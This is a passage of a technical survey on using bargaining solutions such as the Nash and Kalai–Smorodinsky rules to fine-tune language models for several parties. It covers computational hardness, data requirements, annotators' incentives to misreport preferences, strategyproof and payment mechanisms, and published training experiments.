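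Mixing also takes care when a policy makes several choices in a row, as a language model does when it writes word by word. Suppose one model always writes "yes, always" and another always writes "no, never". A coin toss between them produces each phrase half the time. A policy that averaged the two models' probabilities for the second word, regardless of the first, would sometimes write "yes, never". To reproduce the coin toss, the policy has to weight each model's probabilities by how likely that model was to have written the words so far.

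Mandal and Gan solve the general version of this problem. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the probability that it reaches each state and takes each action there at each step. A party's value is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so mixing two occupancy measures traces a straight line in the feasible set, and every mixture corresponds to a policy. Finding the largest Nash product then means maximising a log-concave function over a convex set, which standard methods do efficiently when the rewards and the environment are known.

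A neural network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent a mixture of policies. In a toy example, a policy chooses a blunt or tactful tone for each of two sentences independently, with the same probability p of bluntness each time. Party 1 gets 1 if both sentences are blunt and party 2 gets 1 if both are tactful, so their expected payoffs are (p², (1 − p)²). The best equal outcome is (0.25, 0.25), half of what each party would get from a coin toss between an all-blunt and an all-tactful policy. The developer could achieve the coin-toss result by keeping two sets of weights and choosing one at random for each conversation, but would have to store and serve two models.

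Without convexity, the rules may not pick a single point. Outcomes worth (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same product, so the Nash rule does not give a single answer if a coin toss between them is unavailable. The ray to the ideal point may also miss the frontier. Binois and colleagues use an extension by Hougaard and Tvede, which picks the Pareto optimal point with the largest minimum fraction. They warn against taking the point nearest to the ray, because another point may be just as good for one party and much better for the other. If the model in the running example has to give one fixed answer, the extension picks C, where the fractions are 60% and 75%.

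A non-convex set is harmless in some settings. For groups that share a predictor, Han and colleagues prove that adding lotteries over predictors creates no new Pareto optimal points if the loss is a continuous, convex function of the predictor's parameters, the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex, and the losses are not so extreme that their averages become infinite. This is because, when the loss is convex, averaging two predictors' parameters gives each group a loss no higher than the average of its losses under the two predictors.

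Suppose the right prediction is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. A coin toss between predicting 0 and predicting 1 gives each group an average loss of 0.5, but always predicting 0.5 gives each a loss of 0.25. The losses from predicting p are p² and (1 − p)², the same as the utilities in the example with blunt and tactful sentences. The lottery was better than the compromise in that example because the parties want these numbers to be large, whereas the groups here want them to be small.

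Han and colleagues also show that, if the loss is strictly convex, a point that cannot be improved for every group at once cannot be improved for any group without hurting another. Maximising the smallest fraction then leaves no group able to gain without another losing, even without leximin. Neither result covers a language model trained by adjusting its weights, because the loss is not convex in those weights.

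### Starting from the default

The obvious place to start training is the reference policy, which is often also the default. A small change in the policy changes the product of two gains by

g₂ × (change in g₁) + g₁ × (change in g₂).

When two parties are at the default, both gains are zero, so the gradient of the Nash product is also zero and gives no direction for improvement. With ten parties, the effect of a change in one party's gain is multiplied by the other nine gains. If these are all 0.1, that factor is one billionth. The product is also misleading when both parties are below the default, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to 6, just as gains of 2 and 3 do.

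The logarithm of the product has the opposite problem, because each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain and grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. The logarithm is also undefined at zero and below. Fan and colleagues add a small constant λ to each user's reward before taking the logarithm. With gains, this amounts to lowering every party's default by λ, which makes the result depend on units, as Aldridge's fixed minimum did. A developer could instead start by raising the smallest gain, which still gives a useful direction for improvement at the default, and switch to the logarithm once every party is clearly above its default.

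Sampling also introduces error, because the developer estimates each gain by averaging over a batch of responses. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. If the true gain is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average logarithm is −0.14 instead of 0. The party's weight is 1 divided by its gain, so the estimated weight averages 1.33 instead of 1.

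Even the estimate of the plain product is biased if the developer scores the same responses for both parties. The coin toss between A and B has gains of 5 and 2, so its product is 10. But if the developer samples only one response, one of the estimated gains is always zero, and so is the product. With two sampled responses the estimated product averages 5, and with ten it averages 9. Small batches push the policy-level objective back towards the response-level one and discourage the policy from randomising. Larger batches reduce this error, and so does estimating the gains from a separate, larger sample and keeping the resulting weights fixed for several training steps.

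### What is hard to compute

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the average Nash welfare of each episode is APX-hard. This means that, for some fixed factor, no efficient algorithm can always get within that factor of the best policy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among several people. At each step the agent gives one item to one user, whose reward is the item's value to that user. Nothing is random or unknown, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing which user gets each item.

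Allowing lotteries and judging the policy by averages removes this difficulty, because a half chance of getting an item then counts as half the item. Fan and colleagues note that an earlier method efficiently finds the best policy for the welfare of average rewards. But the hardness proof also applies to a deterministic policy that must balance the parties' raw utilities over many prompts, with prompts in place of items. Zhong and colleagues' guarantees for deterministic policies concern the amount of data, not the computing time. Their simulation has three prompts with nine possible responses each, so they can try all 729 policies, but with 100 prompts there would be about 10⁹⁵ policies to try.

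Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, searches for a good policy but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated total future reward from each action in each state. Welfare Q-Learning stores a separate estimate for each user and also tracks what each user has received so far in the episode. It then takes the action that gives the highest welfare when each user's past rewards are added to their estimated future rewards.

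Keeping track of past rewards can be essential. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except a user of its choice. If the agent has a record of the first step, it can leave out the lucky user so that everyone ends up with 1, but otherwise it has only a 1 in n chance of picking that user.

The algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weighting of the rewards in two small simulated worlds, one with a taxi serving several routes and one with three kinds of resource to collect. It also did better than a policy that alternated between the users' favourites, though only slightly in the taxi world. Learning slowed as the number of users grew.

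Fan and colleagues also claim that the table always converges, but the proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that one update brings any two tables closer together. Suppose two actions are worth (1, 4) and (4, 1.001) in one table. The update uses the second because its product is larger. If the second action is worth (4, 0.999) in the other table, the update there uses (1, 4). The tables differed by 0.002, but the values used in the update differ by 3 before discounting. Even if the table converges, Fan and colleagues say that the result need not be optimal. A table with an entry for every state is impractical for text, and they leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

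### How much preference data the Nash rule needs

Zhong and colleagues ask how good a policy a developer can find from a fixed set of comparisons. They assume that party m's utility for response y to prompt x is

uₘ(x, y) = θₘ · φ(x, y) + C₀,

where φ(x, y) is a known list of d features, θₘ is party m's list of weights on those features, and C₀ is the constant that keeps utilities positive. For a language model, the features could be the internal state from which a reward model computes its score.

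They also assume that every θₘ is a combination of the same r lists of weights, with r much smaller than d. The parties then differ only in how much they care about r underlying qualities, such as frankness or brevity. With 4,096 features, five qualities and 1,000 parties, fitting the parties jointly requires estimating about 25,000 numbers, compared with about 4.1 million if each party is fitted separately.

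After the joint fit, the method builds a confidence set around each party's estimate, containing all the weights that are plausible given the data. The set is wide in directions that the party's comparisons rarely tested. The method then scores each policy by its lowest Nash welfare under any plausible weights, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose one policy has estimated utilities of (5, 5), each of which could be 3 too high, and another has (4, 4), each of which could be 0.5 too high. The worst cases are (2, 2) and (3.5, 3.5), so the method chooses the second policy, whose estimates are lower but more certain.

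With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from the party that supplied the fewest, and δ is the risk of failure that the developer accepts. C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. It is large if that policy relies on features that hardly varied in some party's comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound. Adding parties shrinks the middle term, because all their comparisons help to learn the common qualities.

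If the developer fitted each party separately, the terms in round brackets would add up to roughly d. Sharing therefore improves the bound only when M is larger than about r² log d, which is 208 with the numbers above. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 parties, the terms add up to about 890 with sharing, compared with 4,100 for separate fitting. With 100 parties, sharing gives about 8,550, which is worse than separate fitting. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect sharing to help when the bargain is between two or three large groups.

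The bound may be loose, however. Zhong and colleagues show that on some problems no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of C*√(r/n), but this is well below the bound. In their simulation, with only 24 parties, 24 features and three qualities, the joint fit led to higher Nash welfare than separate fits at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons. Separate fits improved with more data, but pooled reward models remained well behind. The simulated choices followed the model that the method assumes, so the simulation did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

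The same bound holds for maximising the average utility or the lowest utility, so this analysis gives no statistical reason to prefer one rule over another. That result depends on C₀, which keeps every utility well above zero. Gains over a default can be tiny, which makes the geometric mean very sensitive to errors. Suppose party 2 gains 4 and the developer overestimates party 1's gain by 0.01. If party 1's true gain is 4, the estimated geometric mean is 4.005 instead of 4. If its true gain is 0.01, the estimate is 0.28 instead of 0.2.

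Mandal and Gan's results seem to be stronger evidence against the product. They study an agent that learns how its environment works while acting in it, and they bound its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over many episodes. For the lowest value, the bound grows with H², where H is the number of steps in an episode. For the product of n parties' values, it grows with n × Hⁿ⁺¹, and they prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable.

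This is partly a matter of units. Each party's value can be as high as H, so the product can be as high as Hⁿ, and the bound, as a share of that maximum, grows only with nH. But if ten parties must divide limited benefits and each gets a tenth of H, the product of their values is one ten-billionth of the maximum, so an error that is small compared with the maximum could still be large compared with any product they can achieve.

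### Small gains and the ideal point

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides by each party's largest possible gain, so it is least reliable when that gain is small. Han and colleagues' convergence theorem quantifies the problem. Let Δ be the largest possible gain of the group that has the least to gain. With high probability, the lowest relative improvement under the fitted predictor is within

(C / Δ) × ε

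of the best achievable, where C is a constant and ε bounds the error in any group's estimated loss. Under standard conditions, ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smallest group's sample size. If Δ is ten times smaller, the developer needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

For example, suppose a group could gain 1 and actually gains 0.5, and each figure may be off by up to 0.1. The estimated fraction then lies between 36% and 67%. If the group could gain only 0.2 and actually gains 0.1, then with the same errors, the estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 200%. The developer may then give up other groups' gains to help one that only appears to be behind. The theorem therefore requires ε to be less than a quarter of Δ. It also requires the estimates to be accurate for all predictors at once. Han and colleagues say that the usual ways of guaranteeing this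 do not work for overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than the data can determine.

A reward model is also likely to get the largest possible gain wrong. To estimate it, the developer trains a policy to maximise one party's learned utility, and this training favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as those the party really likes. Suppose 1,000 responses are each worth 10 to a party, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score will be about 13.2 on average, even though no response is worth more than 10.

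In the running example, suppose the reward model mistakenly scores A at 12 instead of 10 for party 1. The Nash solution is still C, but the chance of C in the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery falls from 87% to 80%, which lowers party 2's utility from 2.61 to 2.4. The error has this effect even though the policy gives A only one time in five.

Cautious estimates can also do harm. If the developer lowers party 2's entry in the ideal point from 4 to 3 because there is little data on its favourite response, party 2 gets only 2.14, since it now seems easier to satisfy. A better safeguard is to train a policy for each party, ask that party's annotators to judge a sample of the policy's responses, and refit the reward model before bargaining. A tight cap on divergence also helps, because it keeps these policies close to responses that annotators have already judged.

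### Searching for the solution with fitted models

Binois and colleagues find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each measurement takes a lot of time or money. The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the measurements so far. For every untried setting, the model gives a prediction and a margin of error, and the algorithm uses both to choose the next measurement.

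Their simpler algorithm alternates between searching for each objective's best value, its worst value on the Pareto frontier (which they use as the default), and the solution itself. A more sophisticated version combines these searches. It draws many plausible versions of the objectives from the fitted models, computes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for each, and calculates the spread of those solutions. It then takes the measurement expected to reduce that spread the most.

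On two artificial problems, with four and six objectives, the combined search came closer to the true solution than the simpler one did. The gain was much smaller when Binois and colleagues tuned an image classifier with six settings and eight objectives. Another 50 measurements after the initial 50 raised the smallest fraction by about 1%. They explain that the worst values on the frontier were extremely bad, so most options already looked good by comparison.

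In *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) regard the ideal point as the easiest part to estimate, because each entry requires a search over only one objective. The worst values on the frontier are much harder to find. The paper describes a shortcut that takes the best setting for each objective, then finds each objective's worst value among those settings. This needs no extra search, but with three or more objectives it can overestimate or underestimate the true worst value. A developer who uses the reference policy as the default avoids having to estimate the worst values.

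With learned utilities, the ideal point may be the harder part to estimate. Scoring the same response again repeats the reward model's error, so a developer cannot average it out as an engineer can average out noise by repeating a measurement. The search would therefore need fresh human judgements as its measurements. It also handles only a modest number of settings, 13 in Binois and colleagues' largest test, so it could not choose a language model's weights. It could choose the few numbers that set how much each party's reward counts in training, but each measurement would then require a full training run as well as a round of human judgements.

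## Who gains by misreporting preferences

A party can also distort its learned utilities on purpose. The simplest way is to multiply them all by the same number. Annotators can do this without reporting any numbers, because choosing more consistently than they honestly would inflates the fitted utilities, and choosing less consistently shrinks them.

The table shows how various lies by party 2 would affect its true utility in the running example, if party 1 is honest.

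| Rule | Honest report | All utilities × 10 | All utilities halved | C reported as 1.8 | C reported as 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2 |
| Equal gains | 3.43 | 0.88 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 2.86 |

Party 2 benefits from overstating its gains when the solution maximizes the sum of utilities. Under the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains, overstating them hurts party 2 and understating them helps. Neither misreport helps under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the outcome they select.

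An algorithm that only approximates the Nash solution may lack this protection. In Aldridge's two-shopper market, doubling one shopper's report changes the assignment and reduces the product of the shoppers' gains from a small positive number to zero, though she doesn't show that the shopper benefits. Dividing every report by its length fixes this problem, but a shopper can still gain by changing the relative weights in its report. In another of her examples, a shopper gets the item it prefers by understating its interest in the features that the algorithm uses to rank shoppers.

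### Talking down the compromise

Scale invariance does not stop a party from misreporting how much it values one outcome relative to the others. Suppose party 2 reports that C is worth 1.8 instead of 3 and reports everything else honestly. C stays on the reported frontier, because a lottery between A and B that gives party 1 the same 6 units gives party 2 only 1.6. A policy that answers with C with probability t and with B otherwise has reported gains of 6t and 4 − 2.2t. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which is largest when t is 0.91, so the policy now answers with B 9% of the time. Party 2's true utility rises from 3 to 3.09, and party 1's falls from 6 to 5.45.

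Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the ideal point is still (10, 4), but the ray towards it now meets the frontier between B and C, at 87% C and 13% B. Party 2's true utility rises from 2.61 to 3.13, and party 1's falls from 6.52 to 5.22. Even a slight understatement of C's value helps party 2 under this rule, whereas the Nash solution stays at C until the reported value falls below 2.

Party 2 should not understate the value of C too much. If it reports a value below 1.6, C falls below the line from B to A, and both rules choose a coin toss between A and B, which gives party 2 an expected utility of only 2.

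With a bolder lie, a party can exploit the guarantee that nobody falls below the disagreement point. If party 2 reports C as −10 and A as −20, both rules choose B 86% of the time and C 14%, which is worth 3.86 to party 2 and 0.86 to party 1. But party 1 can also lie, and if it reports C as −10 and B as −20, only R appears acceptable to both parties. Each then gets 0 instead of the 6 and 3 that honest reports would give them under the Nash solution.

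### When both parties distort their reports

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two parties who divide a single good under the Nash solution, when each misreports its utility to get as much as it can. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, summarises the result. Everyone knows that each party wants more of the good, and reported utilities must be concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Each party then does best to report the least concave utility allowed, whatever the other reports, and the good is divided equally. In the earlier division of $90, party 2 gets $45 if it reports that every dollar is worth the same to it, but only $30 if it reports that its utility is the square root of its share.

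With several goods, a party can also gain by lying about which ones it wants most. The earlier example with two prompts is such a case if we treat control over each prompt as a good. Party 1 values its favourite answers to the two prompts at 9 and 1, and party 2 values its own at 5 and 5, so the honest Nash totals are 9 and 5. Suppose party 2 pretends to care most about the first prompt, as party 1 does, and reports 8 and 2. The Nash solution then gives party 2 the second prompt entirely and the first prompt 37.5% of the time. Party 2's true total rises to 6.9 and party 1's falls to 5.6.

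Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed two parties who divide several goods and may report any increasing, concave utilities. His result covers a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. In a hypothetical market, each good has a price, both parties have the same budget, and each buys the bundle it truly likes best, up to the amount that exists. If these purchases exactly use up the goods, the resulting division is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, so neither party can gain by changing only its own report.

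In the example, if the prompts cost 8 and 2 and each party has a budget of 5, party 1 buys 62.5% of the first prompt, and party 2 buys the rest of it and all of the second. This is the same division that party 2's lie produced. In the corresponding equilibrium, both parties report utilities of 8 and 2. The reported frontier is then a straight line, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both lie at its midpoint, so the developer can use either one without changing the outcome.

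Each party does at least as well in this equilibrium as it would with half of everything, since it could have afforded that half. But the first prompt's price can be anywhere from one to nine times the second's, so the equilibrium totals range from 9 and 5 to 5 and 7.2. Rescaling utilities before adding them doesn't remove the problem either. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* found that the same divisions are equilibria when the rule maximises the sum of normalised utilities.

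A shared language model is closer to a public good, which everyone consumes in the same amount. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended Sobel's analysis to public goods and to any number of parties. The equilibria again include efficient outcomes, in which each party pays its own price for the public good. Other equilibria can be inefficient unless every party strictly prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them. The paper also assumes that the parties have a private good to pay with, which the parties to a language model usually lack.

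### What truthfulness costs

A method is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two existing methods, MaxMin-RLHF and one that maximises a cautious estimate of average utility, are not strategyproof.

In an example for MaxMin-RLHF, the first response is worth 0.5 to both parties, and the second is worth 0.75 to party 1 and 0.375 to party 2. The method chooses the first response because its lowest utility is higher. If party 1 pretends to dislike a feature that only the first response has, its reported utility for that response falls to zero and the method switches to the second, which raises party 1's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Party 1 also gains from the lie if the policy can randomise, but its true utility then rises only to 0.64.

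They also construct a case in which one liar destroys almost all the welfare under the averaging method by claiming to love a feature that nobody cares about. The case requires the other parties' preferences to be so weak that their utilities sum to no more than the liar is allowed to claim. A single liar could not do this if several of the others felt as strongly as it pretends to.

Their main negative result is that, with k parties, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that every strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or randomise among such rules.

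For example, suppose each of ten parties values its own favourite response at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else close to 0. Following a randomly chosen party's favourite is strategyproof, but it gives each party an expected utility of only about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give every party 0.99. Since every party does worse in expectation, we can call this a loss without adding utilities across people.

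Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. Their method fits each party's weights on a list of features, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Suppose three parties' weights on brevity are −1, 2 and 5. If the third party reports 50 instead of 5, the average rises from 2 to 17, but the median stays at 2.

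The strategyproofness guarantee requires that the model can vary each feature independently. If the model can be franker only by writing more, a party may gain by lying about its preferred length to get more frankness. Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. If each party supplies four times as many comparisons, the most a party can gain by lying falls by half.

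Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the chosen policy's total utility approaches the maximum as the numbers of parties and comparisons grow. This seems to hold only if preferences are distributed symmetrically. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gain 1 unit from a new answer and 30% lose 4, the median is +1 and the average is −0.5, however many people take part. Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, but this also means it doesn't reflect when a minority has more at stake.

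### Charging for influence

A developer can also make lying expensive. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

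The company normalises the rewards, but groups can still gain by reporting more polarised rewards than their true ones. Suppose two groups of equal size compare two responses that the initial model gives equally often. Group 1 values them at 1 and 0.5, and group 2 at 0.5 and 1. With honest reports, each response appears half the time and each group gets 0.75. If group 1 reports 1 and 0 and the penalty is 0.5 times the KL divergence, the model gives group 1's favourite 73% of the time, and group 1's true reward rises to 0.87.

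Sun and colleagues' remedy charges each group for the loss its report causes the other groups, including any increase in the penalty. Group 1 would pay 0.06 if it reported honestly. The lie raises its payment to 0.23, so its reward after payment falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Under this scheme, honesty is always a group's best strategy.

The scheme assumes that rewards and payments share a unit, which is a problem because money matters less to richer groups. It also works only for objectives that are sums. Sun and colleagues say it doesn't extend to Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF.

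Under the Nash solution, payments can't always prevent misreporting if the amount of money at stake is also private. Suppose party 2 is either a high-stakes party that values B at $4 and C at $3, or a low-stakes party that values B at $0.40 and C at $0.18. The Nash solution gives the high-stakes party C every time, but gives the low-stakes party B instead of C 9% of the time, because only the ratio of its two values matters. That 9% chance is worth 9 cents to the high-stakes party and 2 cents to the low-stakes one. The developer would therefore have to charge at least 9 cents for the chance to stop the high-stakes party from posing as the low-stakes one, but at most 2 cents to keep the low-stakes party honest.

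Even for sums, computing exact payments requires one extra training run per group, to find out what the other groups would get without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints instead, which weakens the guarantee, or shorter training runs, which preserve it but can produce negative payments. If every reward may be wrong by up to ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

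Tests of the scheme on Llama-2 7B used two pairs of aims, harmlessness against humour and summary quality against faithfulness. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group, but with payments, honesty was best in every case. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie, and the company chose from a fixed set of blended models.

### How realistic the threat is

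The evidence so far comes from theory and simulation rather than from observed lying by annotators. Annotators who only compare pairs would also find it hard to lie precisely. To make C's learned utility 1.8, party 2's annotators would have to choose B over C 90% of the time instead of 73%, and C over A 86% of the time instead of 95%. If they chose C over A less than 83% of the time, C's learned utility could fall below 1.6, and party 2 would lose a full unit under the Nash solution. With 100 comparisons of C and A, sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, so lying is a poor gamble for a gain of 0.09.

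The bolder lie is easier because annotators only have to follow the fixed order B, R, C, A. Even if the fitted scores were evenly spaced in that order, party 2 would get 3.33 under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. But a developer could detect this lie by asking other members of the party to compare C with R, since honest members would choose C about 95% of the time.

Having many parties limits the damage from misreporting more under some rules than others. Suppose nine parties value response G at 1 and H at 0, while a tenth values G at 0.9 and H at 1. If the tenth pretends that G is worthless to it, its true utility under the Nash solution rises from 0.90 to 0.91, and each other party's utility falls from 1 to 0.9. Under leximin, the same lie raises the tenth party's true utility from 0.91 to 0.95 but lowers each other party's from 0.91 to 0.5.

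A single annotator among thousands has little effect on a party's fitted utilities and little reason to misreport. An organisation has a much stronger incentive if it supplies all of a party's comparisons or, as in Sun and colleagues' setting, a finished reward model.

Exaggerating is risky for a party that doesn't know the rule, since the same exaggeration helps under the sum and hurts under equal gains. Not knowing the rule gives less protection against a party understating how much it values a compromise, which helps party 2 under all three bargaining solutions if the understatement isn't too large. A party may also be able to find a helpful misreport without understanding the rule. In one of Aldridge's simulated markets, a random search through 200,000 possible reports found one that turned a shopper's loss of 9.55 into a gain of 24.06. The search required running the algorithm repeatedly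 with the other shoppers' reports held fixed, which an outside party normally cannot do. But a party that sees how the model changes after each round of training can still learn, much more slowly, which reports work.

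## Attempts to train models toward bargaining outcomes

Several research teams have trained or tuned models with rules related to the bargaining solutions. Their experiments differ most in the bargaining parties, which may be people with different opinions, a user and the model, or goals such as accuracy and brevity that a single developer wants to balance. Some methods multiply the parties' rewards, while others multiply only the small improvements that one training step would bring.

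### People with different views

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt with real groups. People wrote down their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and a 70-billion-parameter language model drafted statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score, and the highest-scoring draft became the group's statement. The welfare functions belonged to a family that ranges from the sum of the predicted ratings to their minimum, with the Nash product in between.

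People preferred these statements to a prompted model's more than 70% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests that the statements depended on what each person had written. But the comparison with a prompted model tests the whole method of writing a consensus, so it gives little evidence about which welfare function is best. The functions also combined levels of predicted approval without subtracting what each member would get if the group agreed on nothing.

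Park and colleagues learn a reward function for each person and merge these functions before they train the policy. Their merging rules range from taking the lowest reward to taking the highest, with a Nash case in between. They also let people report a probability for each response instead of choosing the best one. They show that merging these probabilities is equivalent to merging the rewards under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses.

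This equivalence makes their Nash case quite different from the Nash solution. Under Plackett–Luce, a person's probability for a response is proportional to the exponential of its score, so multiplying two people's probabilities adds their scores. In the running example, the geometric mean of the two parties' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, gives A 60%, C 36%, B 3% and R less than 1%, the same order as their totals of 10, 9, 4 and 0. If we multiply party 2's utilities by 10, B gets 88% and C gets 12%. The result therefore depends on units just as much as it does when we add learned utilities.

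Park and colleagues also design charges that make honest reporting each person's best strategy. They assume that each person wants the group's merged distribution to be close to their own, and that each person's utility rises at a constant rate with money. Annotators who care about the trained model's outputs to users might still have a reason to lie.

Two other projects from 2024 learned a separate reward for each party. MaxMin-RLHF trained language models to raise the lowest reward, while Zhong and colleagues tested their theory of Nash welfare in a small simulation.

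### Choosing among rules by their scores

Vineis and colleagues compare the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules with several others as ways to recommend decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, not as ways to train a language model. One model predicts the outcome of each possible action. A reward function for each stakeholder scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. These scores can come from the stakeholders, fixed rules or synthetic data, and a second model can learn to predict the missing ones.

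The system chooses a rule by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the models to part of the data and testing each rule on the rest. It combines several metrics into a single score for each rule, according to the user's priorities, and uses the highest-scoring rule to make recommendations for new cases.

This replaces a choice among rules with a choice among metrics. Suppose a developer judges the four outcomes in the running example by total utility and lowest utility, rescaling each metric so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0. The Nash solution scores highest if the metrics count equally, the sum-maximizing outcome if the total gets 80% of the weight, and the equal-gains solution if the lowest utility gets 90%. A developer can use the ranking to find the rule that fits a set of priorities, but still has to justify those priorities.

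Vineis and colleagues report that their decisions beat those of purely predictive systems on several metrics. Some advantage is expected, because the predictive systems do not use the stakeholders' rewards. They also say that scoring everyone from 0 to 1 makes the rewards comparable, but a shared range does not determine how much one party's gain should count against another's.

Each recommendation is a separate bargain over one case. This is probably right for loans, because each applicant is a different person, and granting a loan to one does not make it fairer to refuse another. For a language model, the same approach would rule out useful trades between prompts.

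### A user and the model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, treat the user and the language model as the two parties. They start from a game in which the user asks a vague or a detailed question and the model answers directly, asks for clarification, or answers and adds a question. In their example, a vague question with a direct answer is an equilibrium worth 1 to each side, although a detailed question and a fuller answer would be worth 3 to each. The second outcome has a higher sum, product and minimum, so the example supports cooperation without giving a reason to prefer the Nash rule.

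Before it answers, the trained model writes out a discussion of the possible strategies, fills in a table of payoffs for itself and the user, and chooses a strategy from the table. Training rewards each response with the geometric mean √(UL), where U is the user's score and L is the model's.

Nobody's choices determine these scores. Zhu and colleagues set them by hand:

- The user's score gives 50% of its weight to answer quality, 30% to keeping the reasoning short, and 20% to a suitable response length.
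- The model's score gives 40% to answer quality, 20% to response length, 20% to following the reasoning format, and 20% to the quality of the payoff table.

Answer quality is the largest component of both parties' scores, so their interests overlap considerably. With no disagreement point, each score is measured from zero, so the rule is Nash welfare applied to each response separately.

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using 9,000 questions on mathematics, writing, ambiguous facts and safety. They kept a tenth of the questions for testing. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. The table compares the original model with versions trained on three different rewards. The first number in each pair is the user's average score and the second is the model's.

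| Test questions | Original model | Average of U and L | Geometric mean | User's score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.177, 0.322 | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.417, 0.611 | 0.378, 0.519 |
| Writing | 0.097, 0.241 | 0.397, 0.780 | 0.465, 0.753 | 0.472, 0.664 |
| Ambiguous facts | 0.127, 0.227 | 0.618, 0.798 | 0.656, 0.816 | 0.735, 0.500 |
| Safety | 0.233, 0.315 | 0.620, 0.804 | 0.622, 0.824 | 0.751, 0.442 |

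The version trained on the geometric mean has the highest geometric mean on all four sets. But it also has a higher average than the version trained on the average, with 0.514 against 0.459 on mathematics and 0.723 against 0.712 on safety. Training on the average therefore failed to find the policy with the highest average. Some of the difference between the two versions must come from how well each training run went, and not from which outcome each rule ranks highest.

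The missing disagreement point matters little in this comparison. When gains are measured from the original model's scores, the version trained on the geometric mean still has the largest product of average gains on every set. On ambiguous facts, for example, its product is 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the version trained on the average. This check only rescores finished models, and training on gains from the start could have produced different results.

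The choice of zero could still affect training. On mathematics, the average scores are 0.417 for the user and 0.611 for the model, so a small improvement for the user counts about 1.5 times as much as the same improvement for the model. But almost 0.2 of the model's score comes from following the required format, which it does nearly every time. Without that credit, its score would be about 0.41, and improvements for the two sides would count about equally.

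The payoff tables follow a different rule from the training reward. Zhu and colleagues define the best strategy as the one with the largest geometric mean, but in their published training prompt they instruct the model to choose the largest sum. The prompt also allows payoffs as low as −5, and a geometric mean makes little sense for negative payoffs. The safety results have a similar problem. The written description gives a full point for redirecting a harmful request and half a point for simply refusing, but the published judge prompt reverses these scores.

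Three people also rated answers from three versions of the model. Out of 5, the original model averaged 3.46, a version trained to imitate good answers averaged 3.73, and the version trained on the geometric mean averaged 4.15. This is some evidence that the full method produces answers people like. The ratings cannot show whether the geometric mean is a better rule than the average, because the raters did not see answers from the version trained on the average.

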